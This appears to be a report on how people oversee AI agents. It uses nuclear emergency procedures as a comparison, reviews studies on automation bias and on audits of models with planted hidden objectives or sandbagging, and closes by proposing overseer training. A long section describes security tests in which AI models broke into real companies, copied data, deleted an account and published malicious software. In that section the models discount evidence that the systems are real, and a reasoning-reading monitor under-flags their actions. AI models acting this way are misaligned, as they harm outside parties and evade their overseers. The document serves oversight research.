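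Suppose a crew sees what the Three Mile Island operators saw and has to decide whether to cut back the injection. With event-based procedures, they compare the readings with the description of a loss of coolant, in which pressure and level both fall. The level is rising, so the description does not fit. They conclude that the circuit is overfull and reduce the flow.

A symptom-based rule has operators check whether the core still needs the water. About a week after the accident, the NRC told plants with B&W reactors to leave the injection on for at least 20 minutes, and until the coolant was at least 50°F below boiling, unless a second set of pumps had taken over. About six minutes into the accident, the coolant was at about 582°F, roughly its boiling point at the reduced pressure. Under the NRC's rule, the pumps would have stayed on whatever the pressurizer level was. The crew could then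 have looked for the leak while the core stayed covered.

This procedure is as scripted as the old one, because its designers fixed the functions, their order and the thresholds in advance. But it can cover a cause nobody anticipated, provided the cause threatens a listed function and changes something the crew measures. An overseer of an AI agent could likewise limit the agent's access before finding out why it misbehaved.

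### Whether the new procedures worked

The evidence for the change is weaker than its wide adoption suggests. American plants introduced new procedures, simulators, displays and staff at about the same time, so the later accident record cannot show how much the procedures contributed. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, written while the industry was still developing the procedures, concluded only that they could be effective "in theory". It raised the concern that very different accidents can produce the same symptoms.

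A burst steam generator tube, for example, lowers the pressure and level much as other small leaks do. But it also lets radioactive water into the steam system, from which it can reach the open air. The crew has to isolate the damaged generator and lower the pressure, because prolonged injection feeds the leak. So Westinghouse's procedures still include steps for identifying the type of accident, and the ranked functions provide protection if the crew misidentifies it.

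A steam generator tube burst at the Ginna plant in New York State in January 1982. While the crew were lowering the pressure, a relief valve stuck open, and they promptly closed the backup valve. Steam formed at the top of the reactor vessel and the pressurizer level rose, but they kept the injection running. They had avoided both errors made at Three Mile Island, but they erred somewhat in the opposite direction by running the injection for longer than necessary. This helped force open a safety valve on the damaged steam generator, which released some radioactive steam. The core was unharmed. Because the crew knew about the Three Mile Island accident, their success may owe more to rehearsing a known failure than to any change in the form of the procedures.

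Symptom-based procedures reduce the effort of identifying a disturbance, according to Massaiu, a researcher at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, but simulator studies suggest that diagnosis remains important. Specialists in human factors, including Roth, Mumaw and Lewis in 1994, maintain that operators still have to judge whether a procedure applies and whether its path suits the situation. Massaiu adds in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* that real plants have had events that the procedures did not fully cover, in which operators acted on their own initiative.

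The International HRA Empirical Study used Halden's simulator to test methods of predicting human error. Fourteen licensed crews with symptom-based procedures faced a burst steam generator tube. In the ordinary version, all but one isolated the damaged generator within 20 minutes. In a harder version, a steam line broke first and the usual radiation readings were missing. The procedure's main route to the right instructions relied on those readings, and half the crews failed to isolate the generator within 25 minutes.

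The harder version also included a relief valve that failed to close fully. All seven crews whose panel showed the valve as open shut the backup valve within five minutes, but none of the seven whose panel wrongly showed it as closed did. The groups were small and five minutes is a short limit, but the difference was large. The same failure had started the Three Mile Island accident and was famous by then, yet a misleading indicator still hid it from the crews.

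Functions can also conflict. Injecting cold water protects the core, but it can crack an old, brittle vessel if the pressure is high. When both are in equal danger, the ranking puts the core first. This is usually right, though a crew may have to balance the two by reducing the flow at the right moment. IAEA guidance calls for validating emergency procedures to check that they lead operators to the correct actions.

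The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan exposed a more serious limit of these procedures. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, workers there used both emergency procedures and severe accident guidelines but could not prevent extensive damage to three cores. The tsunami had knocked out most of the power for pumps, valves and instruments. At one reactor that evening, a gauge showed water above the fuel when the fuel was already uncovered, so checking core cooling first could not help the crew.

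## Experiments with people checking AI systems

Someone checking a language model often has little evidence besides the model's own answer, unlike a reactor crew, who can compare one gauge with another. Researchers have measured how often people catch wrong answers from such models, and whether courses, warnings or experience of AI errors help. In most of these experiments people expected the AI to be right, whereas an overseer who has just finished a drill expects it to fail in a particular way. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of drills.

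### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people judged a language model's answers to hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

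In Study 1, 192 online participants answered four questions each. They gave a first answer alone, questioned the model and then answered again, typically taking about seven minutes per question. They could not look anything up. Half of them also read two arguments that the model had written beforehand, one for each answer.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. A graph in the paper separates the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong, and the counts in the text imply roughly these figures:

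| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' final answers correct | 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Accepting the model's answer every time | 100% | 0% | 75% |

If rejecting the model's answer counts as reporting a failure, participants had a hit rate of 37.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their criterion was also about 0.6, so they leaned towards accepting the model's answers.

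This was reasonable, since the model was usually right. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, participants should have trusted the model even more and accepted almost every answer. They were too trusting only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it often would in oversight.

Participants found the right answer 72 times when the model was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses or pieced the answer together from information in those responses. A model that was wrong but consistent would give participants far fewer clues to the right answer.

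The models tested are also old, with both versions dating from 2023. Study 1 used GPT-3.5 according to the methods section, although the introduction to that study names GPT-4. Study 2 used GPT-4. Current models are far more capable, so their mistakes are probably rarer and harder to expose by questioning.

Reading an argument for each answer did not reliably improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. In an exploratory analysis, however, the arguments helped when the model was wrong. They may work like the crystal ball in Cohen's critical-thinking training, by making people consider how the first answer could be false. But they also made people less confident in a model that was usually right, and the probabilities people gave were less accurate overall.

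The 106 participants in Study 2, all freelancers, had more time and access to outside evidence. Each judged 48 answers. They read a long answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main groups. For this study, Recchia and colleagues show the split between right and wrong answers only in a graph. The list did not significantly change accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, and it made people less convinced when GPT-4 was right. Experts had judged only about 40% of the listed points likely to help.

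Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong, including participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people who confirmed any one claim in the answer became more confident in its conclusion. The billing overseer could become more confident in the same way after confirming that the agent had opened the email.

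Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong may be ones on which online sources are misleading or hard to understand. In that case, people who had never seen GPT-4's answer might also have grown more confident in the wrong answer. Comparing the two groups on those questions would test this, but ten people are too few for a reliable comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that research can strengthen a mistaken belief, but weaker evidence that the AI's answer biased the research.

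*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of experiments on matching faces, found that wrong AI predictions lowered people's sensitivity (d′) and shifted their criterion. Sensitivity could fall even if the predictions didn't change what people saw, because anyone who simply follows wrong advice will report more false matches and miss more real ones, which lowers d′ on those trials. The researchers cite preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own judgement first, which is the same principle as sequential unmasking.

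### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Physicians who have taken a course on AI are more like trained overseers than online volunteers are. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

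Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

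These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did equally well on those cases in both groups, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large as the table shows. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

The course did not make physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because both groups had taken it and the comparison was between good and bad advice. The trial also did not compare errors that the course had covered with errors that it had not.

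A second trial tested help given while physicians were making decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 physicians with AI training who received recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green rating based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

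The ratings have an advantage over a drill because they can flag kinds of error that physicians have not practised on, but only if other models recognise the error. If all of those models miss a novel failure, a green light will make it look safe. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

Job experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions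 taught everyone to expect good advice, but the study had no group that skipped them, so it cannot show how much they contributed to the errors.

### Experience of errors, warnings and lists of weaknesses

In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted how far they relied on an assistant only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. This supports debriefing after drills. It also means that overseers may learn little about a system's reliability from months of live work if nobody tells them which outputs were wrong.

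In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They could see the errors, and they used the tool less when it failed more often. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than those on hard ones, although many people would find failures on easy diagrams more surprising. The experiment measured whether people used the tool, so it cannot show whether they became better at spotting its errors.

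Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI system that made a systematic error. Stating the system's error rate reduced people's mistakes in the first experiment, as did a general warning in the second. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions, though they copied the system's error less when they later worked alone. The experiments did not test a novel failure, because the system kept making the same kind of error.

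*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of a drill. Twenty people read 20 multiple-choice questions and said whether they would use GPT-3.5, a now old language model, to answer each one. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the model would fail. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found no gain from a similar lesson, but it measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Someone can know that a model will fail on a question without being able to answer it themselves.

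The questions included five that matched none of the failure patterns in the lesson. These, and the subjects on which people got worse, are the most relevant to novel failures:

| Type of question | Correct predictions before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Matching no pattern in the lesson | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
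| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues think that people did worse in the last four subjects because they applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the questions. The billing overseer made a similar mistake by treating a new failure as one from the syllabus. If this explanation is right, teaching people a list of known weaknesses can make them worse at judging cases the list doesn't cover.

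The large gain on questions that matched no pattern is only weak evidence that the lesson transferred, and the losses are only weak evidence that it did harm. The 20 questions fell into 15 categories, so at least ten categories contained only one question. No group judged the questions twice without the lesson. A general change in how willing people were to use the model could also have produced both the gains and the losses, because it would help on some questions and hurt on others.

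Overseers would probably welcome such lists anyway. In the grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants found it more rewarding to use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses than to check every answer. Relying on this knowledge saves time but directs attention away from undiscovered weaknesses.

Overseers' confidence is a poor measure of the training's result. When people in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Seeing their first-round results did not significantly lower their confidence in the second round, even though they caught more defects. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

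A better display can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays for people checking an agent that operates a computer. When shown a long list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect accuracy. In the billing case, such a display might have shown that the five-account limit was missing, but the overseer would still have had to notice the omission.

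### Auditing exercises with planted flaws

In an alignment audit, investigators look for signs that a model is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. To test whether audits work, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask other people to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it did not belong. Four teams then searched the model for concerning behaviour and its cause, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had instilled it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages,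 did not.

The exercise shows that skilled people with good access can work out an unfamiliar objective. This is encouraging for novel failures in one respect, because the teams had not rehearsed this flaw. But they knew they were taking part in an audit and had good grounds to expect a flaw. They therefore had reason to investigate a recipe with unwanted chocolate, which an overseer could reasonably dismiss as a harmless oddity during ordinary work.

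Like the pilots in Casner's study who knew that a stall was coming, participants in the exercise already know that something is wrong, so it tests whether they can diagnose a problem but not whether they would notice one. Because the exercise uses a single flawed model, it also can't measure how often people would wrongly flag a sound one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team altered five models so that some of them would sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability in a test. A second team tried to identify those models. They knew what kind of flaw to look for, but not which models had it, and they could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

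Failure in such an exercise is more informative about live oversight than success. If investigators who know the kind of flaw and have time to search for it cannot find it, an overseer with no warning is unlikely to do better. Investigators who do find it may have succeeded only because they were warned. Including models that do not sandbag improves the exercise by making false alarms possible, but it still does not test whether anyone would have started looking unprompted.

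People who have taken part in several auditing exercises may also come to expect one deliberate flaw with one discoverable cause, because that makes a good exercise. An investigator looking for a hidden objective might overlook a failure like the billing agent's, which came from an accidental omission in its notes. No known study has tested whether experienced auditors make this mistake.

### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

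Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, so overseers may become worse at their work over time even without drills. Agents produce more material than people can read and repeatedly ask for permission to continue, so people start to approve requests without paying attention. They also get less practice doing the work themselves, so they become less able to recognise when an agent has done it badly. If developers then train new models on these people's approvals, the models may learn from poor judgements.

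Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's research. Its evidence is strongest for the claim that people take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite decades of research showing that automation can leave operators less aware of what a system is doing and less prepared to take over.

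The evidence that AI use causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they may only have made less effort while using it, rather than become worse at writing without it. Other evidence is self-reported. The idea that poor oversight will damage the training of later models is a prediction, and the paper does not measure this effect.

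In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at resolving silent defects. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners resolving 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This is weak evidence that using agents does not quickly destroy people's ability to check their work, because only 36 people took part and frequent users may have started with more skill and then lost some of it.

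Loss of skill could easily be mistaken for expectancy bias. An overseer who misdiagnoses a new failure after a year of drills may be seeing it as one of the failures they rehearsed, or may have forgotten how to do the underlying work. Practising that work without AI could help with the second problem but might not help with the first. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare drilled overseers with undrilled colleagues who had spent the same amount of time overseeing agents.

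### The missing comparison

No known study tests overseers who have drilled on AI failures, and similar overseers who have not, on a kind of failure that the drills left out. In March 2026 Gaube and colleagues wrote that the conditions for effective oversight were still not understood, even though the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

Two of the studies each include part of the comparison. Stringham and colleagues taught people known weaknesses and also asked questions outside the lesson, but they had no untaught group. Dissanayake and colleagues tested silent defects before and after visible ones, but encountering one visible defect is much less training than a course of drills. The two physician trials had proper control groups, but every participant had received AI training, so neither trial can measure the effect of that training.

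Adding an untaught group to the study by Stringham and colleagues would have shown whether people got worse in those four subjects because of the lesson or because they answered twice. Even then, the study would have tested whether people can predict a model's failures from the questions alone. An overseer's task is harder because the evidence arrives in a log while the agent is working, and the first sign of a new failure may look like something from a recent drill.

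## The 2026 security tests in which AI models reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during tests of hacking ability. People running such a test expect to see attacks, so they could easily mistake a real one for part of the exercise. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore natural cases for studying expectancy bias in human overseers. However, the developers have published far more about how the models reasoned than about what their staff saw or expected.

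All three companies had used the same outside tester, Irregular, which builds simulated computer networks for models to attack.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases involving its Claude models. Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a piece of secret information. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

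| Model | Intended test | What it did to real systems | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Attack a machine, which the model accidentally made unreachable | Entered another organisation's system and read one person's data | Tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application | Entered a real company with nearly the same name, copied user data and deleted an account | Described the website and its users as real |
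| Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Considered early on that the internet might be real |
| Internal research model | Attack a target that shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered an unrelated organisation's system | Debated whether the internet was real, later recognised a real company and stopped |

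On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search its own old logs, where it discovered these cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July, halted all cybersecurity tests the same day and had found three cases by the next day. The earliest run was from April.

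That search covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch of logs. In August, while collecting material for an outside inquiry, staff found the case involving Opus 4.6, which was then about seven months old. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Someone watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action. At its 81st, it wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about a website's defences, and it published the malicious software about 1,300 actions later. The public software library's security system removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic did not find the test through that removal.

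### The incidents at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. According to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Meta's spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the Muse Spark model internet access during a security test, and that the model had then broken into another company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In its first statements, Meta did not say who had noticed the model's contact with the other company, how long that took or what signs had appeared earlier.

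Google's incident happened in May, also in a capture-the-flag exercise. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said that a Gemini model had entered three websites it misidentified as part of the test, and had stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) includes her statement and a comment from Irregular that all the affected labs had received notice in late July, which was at least eight weeks after Google's test. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that the model retrieved no information.

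If the model stopped because it had recognised real companies, its log probably contained a plain warning in May. Google has not made clear whether anyone read that log before July.

These incidents are not independent evidence about how well people oversee AI, because one mistake in one company's test can produce what looks like a pattern across the industry. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same issue as Anthropic's. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for a scenario about a malicious employee, and their background check missed a little-known website with that name. Models from several customers then attacked the website.

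### How the models discounted the evidence

Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. To measure this bias, its researchers took each result Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed it, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only 1% of them as such in its written reasoning. For the internal research model, in the period when it was testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

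This looks like expectancy bias, but the fresh copies, unlike the original, had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access, so they started with a different prior. The researchers also asked them directly whether each result was real, a question that Mythos 5 had ignored for 27% of the results. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap came from a wrong prior and how much from misreading the evidence.

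Mythos 5 often acted outside the test even when it acknowledged that the internet might be real, so mistaken belief was not the only problem. The researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to publishing the software, and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still took actions outside the test in about 45%, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real reliably stopped it from publishing the software there.

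Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, perhaps by arrangement with the organisers. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%.

An overseer who thinks "this is only a test" may mistakenly believe that the target is fictional, or may know that it is real but wrongly assume that somebody has given permission. Proof that the target is real would correct only the first mistake.

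### What staff believed and saw

Staff did have one false belief, that the test was sealed. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration, and it blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. But holding that belief is different from seeing an attack on a real company and mistaking it for part of the test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated reviews of a sample of logs afterwards. If nobody opened the relevant logs, staff missed the attacks without misreading anything. If someone opened one and mistook the real company for a fictional target, that would be expectancy bias. If staff skipped the logs because earlier tests had gone smoothly, they might have been complacent. Both companies' published accounts leave unclear which of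 these happened and what staff expected to see, so they support no conclusion about expectancy bias.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, may be able to find out. Anthropic has agreed to let it examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. No published findings from this inquiry are known. Interviews would be more useful if METR showed staff the logs only after asking what they had thought at the time, since people who already know the outcome may remember being more suspicious than they were.

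In a July report, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a September report, it withdrew the strong claim about belief because it had relied on what the models wrote about themselves. Anthropic attributes the mistake to its desire to disclose the incidents quickly. An expectation that the models were well behaved might also have contributed, but neither report establishes that.

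Another part of Anthropic's work provides better evidence of people dismissing warnings. Automated monitors flagged some training tasks as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, which left models training on tasks that might reward cheating. Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers did this. They were also dealing with faults that appeared faster than the company could fix them, so workload is as plausible a cause as expectation.

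Comparing the testers with people outside the test is also inconclusive. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face's security team independently detected the OpenAI models' intrusion and began containing it before OpenAI's disclosure. Those defenders had no exercise of their own to which they could attribute the attack. But two of the organisations that Claude models had entered also knew of no exercise, and they had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them. The quality of a company's defences may matter more than whether its staff know about a test.

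### Why the logs were hard to read

The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, and nobody noticed for months. Much of the delay was due to thin monitoring, but the tests were hard to monitor more closely. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. It says that real attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Security software helps little because it also flags the attacks the model is supposed to carry out.

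Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Suppose a reviewer had flagged all six, along with 1% of the harmless runs, or about 1,410 false alarms. A colleague who dismissed every flag as part of the test would have been right more than 99% of the time. That habit would still be dangerous, because the few errors harm people who never agreed to take part.

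To tell real attacks from simulated ones, reviewers can therefore look for connections from the supposedly sealed network to outside addresses, since there should be none. This is much better evidence than an attack in the log, because both kinds of run contain attacks. Searching transcripts for addresses is a poor substitute for checking the connections themselves. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.

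Responsibility was also divided. Anthropic says both companies could have checked the connections beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. Each might have relied on the other to do this, though neither says so. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) points out that leading labs trusted the same start-up to evaluate their systems, which allowed one gap in checking to affect several of them.

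Software monitors can also treat real activity as only a test. Anthropic ran the transcripts through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Another monitor would have blocked 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because the monitor was instructed to allow the intended activity in capture-the-flag exercises.

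The first result supports the principle behind sequential unmasking. A human reviewer could apply it by first listing the systems a model contacted and then reading the model's explanation. No one has tested whether this would help people as much as it helped the monitor.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic and Irregular have described changes to monitoring and test design:

| Change | Company | Bearing on the "only a test" assumption |
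|---|---|---|
| Software blocks unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic | Stops the model before anyone has to interpret the event |
| Testers verify that the network is sealed and the task solvable | Anthropic, including its partners | Makes the assumption more likely to be true |
| Prompts state which systems are off limits | Anthropic, including its partners | Gives monitors a boundary to enforce |
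| Stricter criteria for dismissing flags on training tasks | Anthropic | Makes it harder to dismiss warnings, but in training, not security tests |
| Repeated checks that fictional names are still unused | Irregular | Removes one source of confusion |
| Much more manual review of models' actions | Irregular | Helps only if reviewers can recognise a real attack |
| A team to challenge the company's own assumptions about containment | Irregular | Could address the assumption directly |

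Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to the tests but gives no details. None of the measures these companies have described trains staff to question whether an alarming event is part of a test. Irregular's new team comes closest, but the company has not explained how the team will work.

Anthropic's blocking software acts before anyone has diagnosed the problem, as operators do under the reactor procedures introduced after Three Mile Island. Anthropic reports that the new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but this tests them on a failure it already knew about when it built them.

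The method is also harder to use when a test needs internet access. Irregular argues that some scenarios become unrealistic without it, because real attackers go online. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test in which the model took unauthorised actions. When a test allows internet access, an outside connection is not itself a warning sign, so the monitor has to know which connections the organisers have approved.

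Solvable tasks should make models less likely to look outside the exercise. Two of Anthropic's models searched outside it after their targets became unreachable, and Opus 4.7 did so after failing to find the answer. Anthropic now also asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the description is false and gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as fake.

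Anthropic now includes a simulated version of the incidents in its pre-release tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Evaluators have to decide whether a model that behaves badly in a simulation would also do so when it mistakes a real system for a simulation.

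Alerts from the blocking software still go to a person, who has to work out why the run stopped. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms could assume the alert is another one and restart the test with the connection still open. Restarting would be safer if someone first had to confirm from the network's records that the connection was closed.

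## A training programme for AI overseers

After the 2026 incidents, the companies involved mostly changed their software and their tests. European law and guidance also call for trained overseers, and the guidance recommends exercises built on known failures. Evidence from cockpits, control rooms and laboratories suggests that such exercises are useful but should make up only part of a course. A fuller course would add varied failures, harmless events that look alarming, and practice in checking an explanation. No known study has tested this combination, so the proposal needs its own trial.

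### What European law and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system safely (European Commission, *Article 14*). The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

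The article does not mention expectancy bias. An overseer who has just finished a month of drills may distrust the system and still misread it, and a reminder not to rely on its output would not help. The article's closest requirement is that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but it does not specify how to train them for this.

The Berlin experiment with missed alarms suggested that awareness alone is also weak protection. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. But according to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, separate provisions require overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

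Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same law replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

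Detailed technical standards are also late. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends showing trainees examples of system failures and teaching them how to respond to at least the most common ones. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, includes exercises based on "known failure cases", regular planted anomalies with a record of how quickly and accurately overseers respond, and overseers' authority to halt a system without fear of reprisal.

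Much of this fits the evidence. But as with the water-jar puzzles, overseers can score well on familiar failures and still do badly on others. An institution could complete the checklist without testing its overseers on a failure they had not rehearsed.

In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, Anthropic promised "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". This commitment does not specify how staff should practise the procedures.

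### Actions first, then variety

The course should start with scripted drills, because they served the pilots in Casner's study well in familiar emergencies. Trainees would practise pausing an agent, removing its access, saving its logs and calling the right person until they could do so without thinking about the steps. These drills should cover only actions that are right for almost any cause of a problem. The simulated controls must work like the real ones, since an unrealistic exercise may have taught the first officer of Flight 587 to overreact.

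Trainers would then vary the cause, signs and timing of each failure. A trainee who has seen an agent obey instructions hidden in an email might next find them in a spreadsheet, where they take effect an hour later. After that, an agent might behave the same way without any hostile instructions. This kind of variety helped the Delft pilots land safely after a new combination of failures.

However, those pilots were not reliably better at recognising an unrelated instrument fault, and students in Berlin who had practised with missed alarms were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. The course therefore needs many types of failure, not just variations on familiar ones, and at least one for every function that overseers rely on.

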